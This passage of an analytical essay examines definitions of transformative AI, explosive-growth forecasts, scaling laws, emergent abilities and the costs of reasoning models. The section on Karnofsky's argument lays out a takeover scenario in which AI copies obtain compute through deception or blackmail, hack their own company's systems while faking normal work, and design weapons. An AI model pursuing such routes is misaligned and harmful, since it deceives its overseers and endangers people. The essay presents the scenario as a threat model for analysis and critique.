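Karnofsky later developed his first description, AI that can do the work of scientists, into a more specific idea. In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021), he used the name PASTA, for "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", for AI that can automate all the human activities needed to speed up scientific and technological advance. PASTA could be one system or many. He expected companies to train different AIs to write papers, check them for errors and design manufacturing processes, with "manager" AIs to divide up the work. Eventually, a set of these systems would be able to do all the research work that had once required people.

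Karnofsky thought that progress is slow mainly because human minds are scarce and the population grows slowly. People could run as many copies of PASTA as their computers allowed, and some of its ideas would be cheaper ways to make more PASTA. More ideas would lead to more AI researchers, who would have more ideas. He allowed that PASTA might also edit its own mind and set off the kind of intelligence explosion Good described, but his argument doesn't depend on this. AI that was only as good as humans at building more AI would be enough, because the number of researchers would grow even if their intelligence did not.

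The definition specifies which work AI would take over but not how much faster science would then go. If the AIs were slow and expensive, automating every research task might barely speed up science. Even if the AIs were fast, some experiments would take years.

Tom Davidson, a colleague of Karnofsky's, quantified the effect in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), where he defined explosive growth as world output growing more than 30 percent a year. At 30 percent, about ten times the present rate, the world economy would double roughly every 2.6 years. In a shorter summary, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), he calculates that electrification, which took Britain and the United States from 1880 to 1950, would have taken only seven years at ten times the speed.

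His case for taking this seriously begins with history. Over thousands of years, new ideas such as better farming methods fed more people, and more people had more ideas, so economic growth sped up. Around 1880, people in rich countries began to have fewer children even as they grew wealthier, which broke this feedback loop, and growth has been roughly steady since. AI that could replace human workers would restore the loop, because a richer economy could build more AI workers.

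Davidson illustrates the difference with laptops. Giving a billion good laptops to the workers who would benefit most raises output. After ten billion, another billion adds almost nothing, because there aren't enough people to use them. An AI that can do anything a person can do with a laptop removes that limit.

Davidson discusses several objections to this. Growth of 30 percent is far above anything on record, new ideas are getting harder to find, and a few essential tasks that AI can't do might hold back all the others. In the most thorough survey he found, every expert thought it 90 percent likely that income per person would grow by less than 5 percent a year, on average, up to 2100. He discounts this somewhat, because the survey didn't prompt the experts to think about advanced AI, and on average they rated their own expertise at only 6 out of 10. He gives explosive growth this century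 a probability of at least 10 percent, and he gives at least 25 percent to near-stagnation, with the economy doubling only about every fifty years by 2100.

Forecasters liked the growth threshold because it gave them something to measure. Ajeya Cotra, another of Karnofsky's colleagues, used "transformative AI" to mean AI that makes world output grow by 20 to 30 percent a year, and estimated when it would arrive. Davidson thinks that explosive growth would require AI able to replace people in most jobs, including scientific research, starting businesses and running factories. Such AI would be close to AGI, so the growth threshold brings back much of what Karnofsky had dropped. An AI that transformed only surveillance or warfare could meet Karnofsky's definition without reaching the growth threshold.

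Economic growth could also speed up too late to serve as a warning. Nine months before Yudkowsky criticized Christiano's growth test, Daniel Kokotajlo used the history of empire to make a similar point in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020). By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but growth in world output didn't really pick up until around 1850. Kokotajlo admits that the analogy is loose, but one clear case is enough to show that countries can gain great power long before world economic growth speeds up.

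### Could human-level AI win by numbers?

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Karnofsky argued that AI could defeat humanity without being superintelligent. He sets aside Bostrom's picture of an AI that hacks, manipulates and invents weapons far better than any human, and supposes instead that AI can only do what a capable person working remotely from a computer can do. He thinks humanity would still be in trouble, because there could be so many of these AIs.

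The argument relies on the fact that training a model costs far more than running it. Developers train a model once, and afterwards they can use the same chips to run copies. With figures adapted from a report by Cotra, the calculation goes like this:

1. Training the first human-level model takes 10³⁰ FLOP.
2. Running one copy takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second.
3. The compute that trained the model could therefore run one copy for 10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds.
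4. A year has about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, so this comes to about 317 million years of work, or one year of work by 317 million copies.

That is about 6 percent of the world's working-age population and more than a hundred times the number of people in the US armed forces. The copies could then earn money to rent more chips and find ways to run more copies on each chip. Karnofsky thinks their number could quickly reach billions.

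Karnofsky assumes that the AIs are working together to overthrow humanity, so that he can consider whether they could do it separately from whether they would want to. People could try to switch off the servers, so the AIs would first need somewhere safe to run. They might use money, deception or blackmail to get people to rent property and computers for them. Or they might break into their own company's systems and make it look as though they were still doing their jobs. From there, they could make money, design weapons and recruit more allies. Karnofsky suggests that if hundreds of millions of skilled people on another planet were trying to bring down civilization over the internet, nobody would be reassured that they had no bodies on Earth.

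The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends almost entirely on the ratio between two guesses. The usual rules of thumb for language models give a very different answer. Generating a token takes about a third as many operations as training on one, so the compute used to train a model on 10 trillion tokens could generate about 30 trillion. If a human-level worker needs to generate ten tokens a second, which is also a guess, this is enough to run about 95,000 copies for a year.

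Ninety-five thousand tireless experts would be a formidable organization, but they would not rival the human species. To reach 317 million copies on these assumptions, developers would have to train the model on about 33,000 trillion tokens. The true number could fall almost anywhere between these two figures. If developers spent ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, the number of copies would rise elevenfold, to about a million. If each copy had to reason at a hundred tokens a second, the number would fall by a factor of ten.

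A small starting population wouldn't refute the argument, because the copies could still multiply. But that would take time, and meanwhile people would control nearly all the world's money, factories and weapons. The argument relies on numbers to make up for the lack of superior intelligence. Yudkowsky remarked that six humans have only a fair advantage over one human, and at first the AIs would be outnumbered.

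The first human-level model might also be very expensive to run. In one scenario in Kokotajlo's essay, an AI costs $10,000 per hour of thought. Running one copy around the clock would cost about $88 million a year, so a company with $10 billion could run about 114 copies for a year. The AI in the scenario wins anyway, perhaps by convincing the government that its safeguards are good enough, but then its success depends on being clever and well placed and very little on the number of copies.

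Karnofsky also considers what would happen if people kept the number of copies small. He thinks this could be dangerous too, because a single escaped AI could break into many of the world's computers and copy itself onto them. That is possible, but the AI would have to be very good at hacking and avoiding detection, so the argument no longer depends on numbers alone.

The argument also assumes that the copies would cooperate. If many companies and governments have their own AIs, one might expect the AIs to keep each other in check. Karnofsky replies that this won't help if the AIs side with one another against people. This is true, but it comes close to repeating the assumption. One of the main things a sceptic would want to know is whether AIs built by rivals would join forces.

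Even so, the argument shows that the capability premise doesn't require a machine smarter than everyone. The premise could also be true of human-level AI systems, if there were enough of them working together. But it does require AI with broadly human skills in research and planning, and plenty of AI that would count as transformative lacks those skills.

### Problems with defining AI by its effects

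Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) argue in *AGI is not a milestone* that people can't use definitions based on impact to recognize when the important moment has arrived. Their example is OpenAI's 2018 definition of AGI, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". They regard whether a system meets this definition as a fact about the world rather than about the machine. Whether an AI can outperform a medical researcher, for instance, depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people, so no laboratory test can settle the question. New technologies also take decades to spread through an economy, so when a company releases a system, nobody can yet tell whether it will be transformative.

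Defenders of the term have mostly answered by defining it in terms of potential effects. Most of Karnofsky's detailed definition concerns what AI *could* do, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone define all their levels by potential effects because nobody can know the actual ones in advance. In a passage Kokotajlo quotes, Cotra defined transformative AI as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it wherever it was profitable. Open Philanthropy added that a transition can become inevitable before most of it has happened, just as the effects of the industrial revolution may already have been inevitable by 1810.

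Narayanan and Kapoor make the good point in response that nobody will know what AI can do in real work until it has spread through the economy. That makes "transformative AI" a poor trigger for regulation, but it could still be a reasonable target for a foundation deciding in 2016 what to prepare for. Even so, forecasters drifted back towards defining advanced AI by its abilities. A later Open Philanthropy report on takeoff speeds uses AGI, defined as AI that could readily perform about 100 percent of cognitive tasks.

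"Transformative AI" is also an odd term to base a risk argument on, because it covers so many good outcomes. AI that cured most diseases and made everyone rich would be transformative. Karnofsky intended this, since he wanted a term for AI that matters, whether it helps or harms. But transformative AI need not be able to cause a catastrophe by itself, and if Kokotajlo is right, AI could seize power before it had transformed anything. The term is therefore a rough guide to when the stakes are high, and it can't replace the capability premise.

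A related complaint is that the term hides which ability would do the damage. Surveillance AI is dangerous because of the governments that might use it, while an automated scientist is dangerous because of what it might invent, so the two would need quite different safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor add that people often confuse capability, which is how well a system solves the tasks it is set, with power, which is its ability to change its surroundings. In their view, people decide how much power to give AI, and businesses will have strong reasons to keep it under supervision. Karnofsky instead expects companies to put huge numbers of AIs in charge of decisions and robots because doing so is profitable.

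The distinction between capability and power is useful, but the two aren't independent. An AI that can find security holes or persuade people has the means to gain power that nobody gave it. If so, the capability premise depends mostly on how good AI is at hacking, persuasion and secret planning, and calling AI "transformative" doesn't specify its skill at any of these.

### "Powerful AI" and the return of superintelligence

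Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed another alternative, "powerful AI", in 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor report that he described both what it could do, such as proving unsolved theorems and writing difficult software from scratch, and how it could act, such as giving directions to people, ordering materials and directing experiments. They object that this description combines capability and power. It does, but a catastrophe would require both, so combining them may be an advantage in a risk argument. Amodei also expected that the computers used to train such a model could run millions of copies of it, which is Karnofsky's argument from numbers on a smaller scale.

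The term "transformative AI" is still in use. Coefficient Giving has a programme called Navigating Transformative AI, which a staff member describes in *A personal letter on transformative AI* (2026). But the older word, "superintelligence", has returned in official use. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work out how to control superintelligence. The team planned to build an AI researcher of roughly human level and then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work, but OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later. In October 2025 the Statement on Superintelligence, organized by the Future of Life Institute, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely, and strong public support. In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House Accord on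 Super Intelligence. By then, most people who used the word meant what might come from training neural networks with far more computing power, rather than a small program that rewrites its own code.

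## Why would more computing power produce more general intelligence?

People who expect superintelligence to come from bigger training runs usually rely on three claims, and often run them together:

1. The Bitter Lesson is a generalisation about history. Over seventy years of AI research, general methods that use a lot of computation have beaten methods that depend on human expertise.
2. Scaling laws are measurements. They are formulas, fitted to real training runs, that relate a language model's prediction error to its size, data and compute.
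3. The scaling hypothesis is a prediction. It holds that general intelligence will emerge from simple learning methods, given enough compute and data.

Someone can accept the history and the measurements and still reject the prediction. The capability premise depends on something like the prediction, which is the hardest of these claims to test.

### The Bitter Lesson

The name comes from *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay by Richard Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, which draws on four fields. Chess researchers spent years putting human understanding into their programs, but the machine that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive search. Go followed the same pattern about twenty years later, with programs that used search and self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words,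 phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers once designed programs to look for edges or cylinders, but neural networks that learned what to look for did much better.

Sutton attributes the pattern to the falling cost of computation. Researchers plan a project around the computers they have, and adding human knowledge is then one of the few ways to get better results. Soon after the project ends, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it perform better. He thinks search and learning are the two methods that can use almost any amount of computation.

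This is good evidence against the assumption behind seed AI that people must understand intelligence before they can build it. But it has some serious gaps as a premise in an AI risk argument.

Sutton picked fields in which more computation worked well and left out problems where it helped little, so his essay can't show how often the approach works. His examples also have fairly clear measures of success, unlike running a company or planning a war. The economist DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts the pattern and asks which kinds of problem it covers.

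Human design also contributed more to these victories than it might seem. Sutton says that learning did little for the 1997 chess machine, so people must have supplied much of its judgment about which positions were good. He also says that modern vision networks keep convolution, which applies the same small pattern detector all over an image. People built that in because a cat looks much the same on the left side of a photograph as on the right. The history therefore supports building less human knowledge into AI systems, but it leaves open whether researchers need another design idea or two before more computing power is enough.

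Then there is the data. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, language models need an enormous stock of human writing, a dependence that Sutton himself later criticised.

Finally, "The Bitter Lesson" argues that general methods beat hand-built ones, but doesn't predict how far they will take AI or when. If general methods levelled off 60 percent of the way to human ability and hand-built methods stopped at 40 percent, Sutton would be right, but there would be no superintelligence.

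### The first scaling laws

Researchers measured the gains from scale using the pretraining loss. For each token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the pretraining loss is the average of these values over a large body of text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it a probability of one tenth would have a loss of 2.30.

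Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many Transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. The models had between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, and their datasets ran from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The loss followed three simple formulas, each of which applies when nothing else is holding the model back:

- Parameters: *L* = (8.8 × 10¹³ / *N*)^0.076
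- Tokens of data: *L* = (5.4 × 10¹³ / *D*)^0.095
- Compute, divided as well as possible between size and data: *L* = (3.1 × 10⁸ / *C*)^0.050, where one unit of *C* is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

These are power laws with small exponents, so each doubling of the input cuts the loss by the same small percentage. Doubling the parameters cuts the loss by about 5 percent, and multiplying the compute by ten cuts it by about 11 percent. By the compute formula, halving the loss would take about a million times as much compute.

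When Kaplan and colleagues kept the number of parameters fixed and varied the ratio of a network's width to its depth by a factor of 40, the loss changed only slightly. This was encouraging for anyone who hoped to make progress without new designs, although all these networks already shared one successful design.

### Chinchilla and a worked example

Kaplan and colleagues also concluded that developers should spend most of any additional compute on larger models. They recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained over 400 models at DeepMind for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and found that model size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for the same tenfold increase in compute.

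"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" traced part of its disagreement with Kaplan's team to the learning rate schedule, which controls how quickly the adjustments to the parameters shrink during training. Kaplan's team used one schedule for every length of run, so a short run stopped partway through a schedule meant for a long one and gave worse results than it would have with a schedule of its own length. This understated how well a model can do with less data. Small computing budgets therefore seemed to call for smaller models and more text than they really did, which made the best model size appear to grow faster with the budget than it does.

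To test their recipe, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter of Gopher's 280 billion parameters but was trained on more than four times as much text. It beat Gopher on a large range of tests, and scored 67.5 percent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, over 7 points higher than Gopher. The improvement came from dividing the same compute differently between model size and training text, so it counts against interpreting the Bitter Lesson to mean that only the amount of compute matters.

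Their formula for the loss is

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

with *E* = 1.69, *A* = 406.4, *B* = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. *E* is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because nobody can know for certain what a writer will put next. The other terms are the extra loss from having a finite model and finite data.

Take a model of Chinchilla's size, and then one with ten times the compute split evenly:

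| | 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 221 billion parameters, 4.4 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable loss | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Loss from limited size | 0.083 | 0.056 |
| Loss from limited data | 0.163 | 0.118 |
| Total | 1.94 | 1.86 |

Ten times the compute lowers the loss by less than 4 percent. The typical probability that the model gives to the right token (the geometric mean) rises from 14.4 to 15.5 percent. Most of the loss is unavoidable, and the avoidable part falls by 29 percent. Neither reduction measures how much more the larger model can do.

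The published constants turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a graph and found that the formula fitted them badly. Hoffmann's team had rounded the constants too much, and their fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected formula is

*L* = 1.82 + 482/*N*^0.348 + 2085/*D*^0.366

In the worked example, this gives a fall from about 1.97 to 1.92.

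The correction supports the main finding. The original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, but the new ones imply about 20, which is the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used to train Chinchilla. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also found that the advice holds under various changes to the analysis. But the correction raised the estimate of the unavoidable loss from 1.69 to 1.82, which cuts Chinchilla's estimated avoidable loss by more than a third. We therefore can't be confident about how close a model is to perfect prediction.

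Such a formula can also be extended only so far. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats scaling laws as local empirical models because the slope can differ from one range or setting to another. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) points out that Hoffmann's experiments stopped at around 100 tokens per parameter, while a developer who expects many users may want to train a small, cheap model on hundreds or thousands of tokens per parameter.

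In 2013 Yudkowsky asked both sides of the takeoff debate to write down their return curves. Scaling laws are the nearest thing anyone has produced, and they show steeply diminishing returns. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance rises as prediction error falls. But an intelligence explosion depends on returns in the ability to do AI research, which might be far better or worse than the returns in prediction error that scaling laws describe.

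### The scaling hypothesis

In May 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor GPT-2. GPT-3 could often do a new task after being given a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had designed it for this. The independent writer Gwern Branwen had expected the gains from scale to start tailing off before 100 billion parameters. He wrote in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay published that month, that he had been wrong to doubt the people who believed in scale.

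The scaling hypothesis has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, once researchers have a design that scales, they can simply train larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on a large amount of varied data. In the weak version, which Gwern attributes to DeepMind, researchers must still invent a series of components, roughly as evolution did for the mammalian brain, and can then scale each one up.

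Gwern needs to explain why a network that only predicts text would learn to think. He measures its error in bits per character, which is the same kind of quantity as the loss in different units:

1. A network that guesses at random needs 8 bits per character. Learning which letters are common gets it down to about 5.
2. Learning which words exist gets it to 3 or 4, and learning which words occur together gets it below 3.
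3. At around 2 bits, its sentences start to make sense. Further gains are small and hard to get. A model that always knows whether Janelle is "he" or "she" beats one that guesses by less than 0.02 bits per character.
4. Humans manage about 0.7 bits. To close the gap, the model must stop making the mistakes that people don't make. It must remember who is dead, know what happens to ice cream in a freezer, and follow the scheming at a dinner party.

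The cheap statistical tricks therefore run out first, and what remains requires understanding. Gwern's slogan is that "the last bits are deepest".

Gwern argues that a network can't keep improving its predictions by memorising, because memorising more examples takes up too much room. A small table of sums may take up less room in the network than a method for adding, but the internet contains far too many sums for any table. With enough examples, the simplest way to predict them all is to do the addition.

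This is a persuasive account of what an ideal predictor would need to know, but a much less persuasive reason to think that training will produce one. Gwern himself acknowledges that there might not be enough text, that the network might have to be impossibly large or need a different design to handle abstraction, and that it might keep absorbing facts without ever learning to reason. Training rewards a lower average error, and correcting a rare failure of logic may reduce that error less than learning thousands of obscure names.

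GPT-3 answered some of these doubts, though he thinks it largely answered them all. An affordable network of a known design had learned abilities that many researchers thought would need new ideas. But GPT-3 was still well short of human-level prediction, so it couldn't show that the last bits were achievable.

Gwern also seems to have mixed up units when he says that GPT-3 halved GPT-2's loss, from about 3.3 to 1.73. The first figure is in bits, but the second comes from a formula that uses natural logarithms. In natural-log units GPT-2's loss is about 2.3, so the drop is about 25 percent. If anything this helps his argument, since a smaller drop brought the same striking improvement. But it also shows how little anyone could infer about ability from the loss alone. Gwern asked what a further large drop would bring, and answered that he didn't know and that, as far as he knew, nobody else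 did.

### Do new abilities appear suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of abilities that small models lacked and large ones had. It defines an ability as emergent if extrapolating from smaller models' results would not have predicted it. For example, GPT-3's score on simple arithmetic stayed near zero while training compute grew by several orders of magnitude, then jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP.

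Results on one language test support the scaling hypothesis. Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the architecture or training objective might be to blame. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, later beat chance without the major design changes they had proposed, so the task had required more compute rather than a new insight.

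Abilities that appear suddenly would be bad for safety. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) recounts a 2022 warning by Deep Ganguli and colleagues that dangerous capabilities might appear without notice as models grew.

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo asked whether emergent abilities were a mirage. In their abstract, quoted in *Emergence* (2025), they blame "the researcher's choice of metric" for the apparent jumps. Some metrics can make steady improvement look sudden. Suppose a model must give a ten-digit answer and gets no credit unless every digit is right. If it gets each digit right 70 percent of the time, it gets the whole answer right about 3 percent of the time. At 90 percent accuracy per digit, it gets the whole answer right 35 percent of the time, and at 99 percent, it does so 90 percent of the time.

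Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. On six of their tasks, the loss was already improving while the scores stayed flat. But they doubted that scoring fully explained the jumps, because they also saw them on multiple-choice tasks, where a model doesn't have to get a long string exactly right.

Later work partly supports both sides. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) replaced right-or-wrong scoring on two exam benchmarks with continuous measures, such as the probability of the correct choice. Performance still began to improve sharply only once the pretraining loss fell below a threshold. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) attributes some of the jumps to having too few models. With only five models spread over many orders of magnitude, a steep but smooth curve looks like a sudden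 jump. With more models, the researchers could often use those that were barely better than chance to forecast where performance on a task would start to rise sharply. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, because researchers also see sharp changes in continuous measures within single training runs.

So "mirage" was too strong, and so was the claim that nobody can predict these abilities. But the debate about metrics matters less for risk than it first seems, because partial success often counts for nothing in the real world too. If a cyberattack has twenty steps and fails unless every one works, an AI that is 90 percent reliable at each step succeeds 12 percent of the time, and one that is 99 percent reliable succeeds 82 percent of the time. Smooth improvement in the underlying skill may therefore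 make a harmless system dangerous quite quickly. It also offers a chance of warning, provided somebody is measuring the right skill beforehand.

### From lower loss to danger

To get from scaling laws to the capability premise, one needs a chain of claims:

1. More compute will keep lowering the loss.
2. A lower loss will bring broader ability.
3. Broader ability will include great skill at research and strategy.
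4. AI with that skill could overpower humanity.

The scaling laws support the first claim well within the range that researchers have measured, and less well beyond it.

There is decent evidence that models become more capable as their loss falls. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher and also did better on exams. A forum post called *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* used this connection to make forecasts. It fitted GPT-3's benchmark scores to the loss and used Kaplan's laws to project both. But a correlation on benchmarks doesn't establish how much general ability each further drop in loss adds. Another post, *larger language models may disappoint you*, predicted that larger models would produce text that sounded more like reasoning, but that this would achieve little. A supporter of scaling who writes as janus agreed that the crux was whether a falling loss makes models smarter fast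 enough to matter.

The list that Wei and colleagues compiled is evidence against the sceptical prediction. Having models write out their reasoning before answering didn't help those trained with less than about 10²³ FLOP, but it improved the answers of larger ones. It is hard to see why reasoning that was only for show would produce more correct answers. However, the problems were short and had known solutions.

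Better text prediction may not make a network equally better at research and strategy, because published text contains many finished proofs and successful plans but much less of the failed work that led to them. A network could become excellent at predicting the write-up without becoming good at choosing what to try next. Gwern would reply that human writing is full of people pursuing goals, so a good predictor has to model how they plan. He cites SayCan, a robot system that used a language model to plan how to fetch someone a can of Coke, which shows that planning can carry over from text into action. But planning against intelligent opponents is much harder than fetching a drink, and no scaling law for text measures how much harder. Developers can also train these skills directly by reinforcement learning, but then the case for the third claim depends on how well that training works rather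 than on the scaling laws for text prediction.

Even an accurate forecast of a model's loss is almost no help in judging the last claim, that AI could overpower people. That depends on what AI can get access to, how many copies run, and how well people defend themselves. Karnofsky's argument from numbers is one reason to think AI could do it, and that argument doesn't use the loss. Gwern himself raised this difficulty in the thread *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*. He wrote that nobody has a "take-over-the-world-ELO", something like the rating that ranks chess players, so there is no smooth curve of dangerousness to extend.

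### If no insight is missing

The scaling hypothesis changed risk arguments even though it was only loosely linked to danger. GPT-3 gave people a reason to think known methods were more likely to be enough for AGI than Christiano had estimated. If the strong version of the hypothesis is true, building dangerous systems requires no new insight, mostly just more money, chips and data.

This makes the problem more urgent. Nobody has to wait for a breakthrough, so the timing depends largely on how much companies choose to spend. Gwern put the cost of training GPT-3 at about $5 million and noted that governments and large companies could easily afford a hundred times as much. Competitors can also follow quickly, because a successful model shows them that the method works, which is the most valuable secret. Christiano's case for starting safety work on existing systems also becomes stronger.

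Gwern complained that experts who dismissed the risk had no model of how AI progresses, and that they would say the same reassuring things whether or not the scaling hypothesis was true. The complaint is fair against anyone who is sure that AGI is far off but can't say what is missing. But supporters of the hypothesis also have a burden of proof. Critics' failure to name an obstacle is only weak evidence that there isn't one, especially when supporters can't say what the next drop in the loss will bring.

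The case for urgency doesn't depend on the strong hypothesis being true, because even a modest chance that known methods are enough would justify a good deal of work on making them safe. The weak hypothesis isn't very reassuring either, because if one more idea is needed, somebody might find it at any time. If companies have already built enormous computers for other models by then, the idea could be applied at full scale almost at once.

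## Is scaling still working, and what is being scaled now?

Four years after GPT-3, some of the people who had done most to make scaling work began to say that its original form, pretraining larger models on more text with more compute, was reaching its limits. Companies have since put a growing share of their compute into reinforcement learning and into longer reasoning when the model runs. "Scaling" now refers to several kinds of investment, and one can stall while another improves.

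### The slowdown debate of 2024 and 2025

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, told the NeurIPS machine learning conference in December 2024 that pretraining as people knew it would end. Compute keeps growing as chips improve and companies build bigger clusters, he argued, but training data does not, because there is only one internet, whose text he compared to a fossil fuel. He named agents, synthetic data and inference compute as possible successors to pretraining, and he still expected superintelligence eventually.

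Two months later OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model yet. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had since left, said each half-step in the version number had meant roughly ten times the pretraining compute. He put five pairs of answers to an online vote without saying which came from the new model, and most voters preferred the older model's answer in four of the five pairs. OpenAI charged developers $75 per million input tokens, thirty times its price for GPT-4o, and withdrew GPT-4.5 from its API within five months.

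GPT-4.5 is weak evidence that pretraining had hit a wall, though many people concluded that it had. On the corrected Chinchilla formula, ten times the compute lowers the loss by only about 2.5 percent, so the scaling laws predicted a modest improvement. People were disappointed because the improvement cost so much and they could hardly notice it when chatting with the model.

GPT-5 followed in August 2025 and looked like a retreat from scaling. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* argues that OpenAI took a smaller model and put its effort into post-training, the reinforcement learning and other training done after pretraining. OpenAI could have done the same with GPT-4.5, but post-training requires many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model, and high-quality data, which takes time to design and collect. OpenAI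 was also in a hurry because Anthropic's models had been beating its own at coding.

If Epoch AI is right, OpenAI chose the smaller model because it was better value for money that year, and larger models could still be better. OpenAI has since returned to pretraining. The web page *GPT 6* quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, describing GPT-5.5 in April 2026 as "a new base, as a new pre-train".

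### Reasoning models

OpenAI had found its next method, training reasoning models, well before the public doubts about scaling began. In *An Alien Mind*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), recalls that mid-2023 results from a project called RLSlow gave the company confidence it could scale up this training. OpenAI released a preview of its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024.

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, in areas like mathematics and coding. The models pick up habits such as checking their work or abandoning a failing approach. Whether this training adds new abilities or only draws out those already learned in pretraining is a separate dispute.

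The method lets developers also scale the compute they use for reinforcement learning and the compute the finished model uses for each answer. OpenAI tested o1 on the AIME, a difficult mathematics exam for American high school students. GPT-4o solved 12 percent of the problems, and o1 solved 74 percent with one attempt at each. o1's score rose to 83 percent when it made 64 attempts at each problem and took the most common answer, and to 93 percent when a trained scorer chose among 1,000 attempts.

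These results are impressive, but the inference compute required rose quickly. Going from 74 to 83 percent took 64 times as much, and the next ten points took about sixteen times as much again.

### Ord on the cost of scaling

OpenAI published two graphs with o1, one for training compute and one for inference compute. In both, accuracy rises in roughly a straight line, but the compute axis is logarithmic. In *Inference Scaling and the Log-x Chart* (2025), Ord points out that a straight line on such a graph means the compute required rises exponentially as accuracy improves.

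He compared the two slopes in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025). To raise the score from about 20 to 80 percent, OpenAI needed roughly 100 times the inference compute. From the slope for reinforcement learning, he estimated that the same improvement through reinforcement learning alone would take about 10,000 times the training compute. He roughly estimated that matching a full step in the GPT series, which had needed about 100 times the pretraining compute, would take 1,000 times the inference compute or a million times the reinforcement learning compute.

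Part of his explanation is that reinforcement learning provides very little information. In pretraining, the network gets a correction at every token. A reasoning model might write 10,000 tokens and then get at most one bit of information, which is whether its final answer was right.

At first, companies could still scale up reinforcement learning without adding much to their total training compute, because they had done so little of it. If reinforcement learning uses 1 percent of training compute, doing ten times as much raises the total by 9 percent, but once it uses half, doing ten times as much multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought the industry was already close to that point, because in July 2025 xAI indicated that it had used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for its model Grok 4 as on pretraining.

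He also argued that much of the benefit of this training comes from teaching models to make good use of longer reasoning. If so, companies have to pay for the longer reasoning with every answer, whereas they pay for pretraining once and can spread the cost over all their users.

Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI replied in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly, and that there is very little data on how reinforcement learning scales. Both points are fair. Epoch AI had found in March 2025 that the price of matching a fixed benchmark score was falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark. Even if the price fell only tenfold a year, an answer that needs 100 times the usual compute would cost as much in two years as an ordinary answer does today. On the second point, Ord's slopes come from one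 company's graphs of one exam, with no numbers on the compute axis.

But Denain's reply concerns abilities that already exist. Developers still have to pay full price for each new ability at first, and Ord's figures suggest that this price will keep rising steeply. A high price would initially limit the number of copies, which would weaken Karnofsky's argument from numbers, though the number could grow quickly as the price falls.

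So far the rising cost has not slowed progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, with GPT-5 set at 150. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. The best score went from 136.6 for o1-mini in September 2024 to 150 for GPT-5 eleven months later. This is good evidence against a slowdown, but it doesn't refute Ord, because the index tracks ability over time and companies have been spending much more each year.

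### OpenAI's loss figures

Until late 2026, outsiders could only guess whether pretraining itself was still improving. In November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, also by Pachocki, which gives the log-perplexity of the company's models from GPT-3.5 onwards. Log-perplexity is another name for the pretraining loss, and lower is better. Longer reasoning does not reduce it, so the series isolates the pretraining progress that Sutskever had said would end.

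OpenAI measured the loss on its own internal code. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, went through the graph model by model. The table combines his reading with the figures in Pachocki's text and one figure from Microsoft.

| Model | Log-perplexity | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | Productive use of written-out reasoning |
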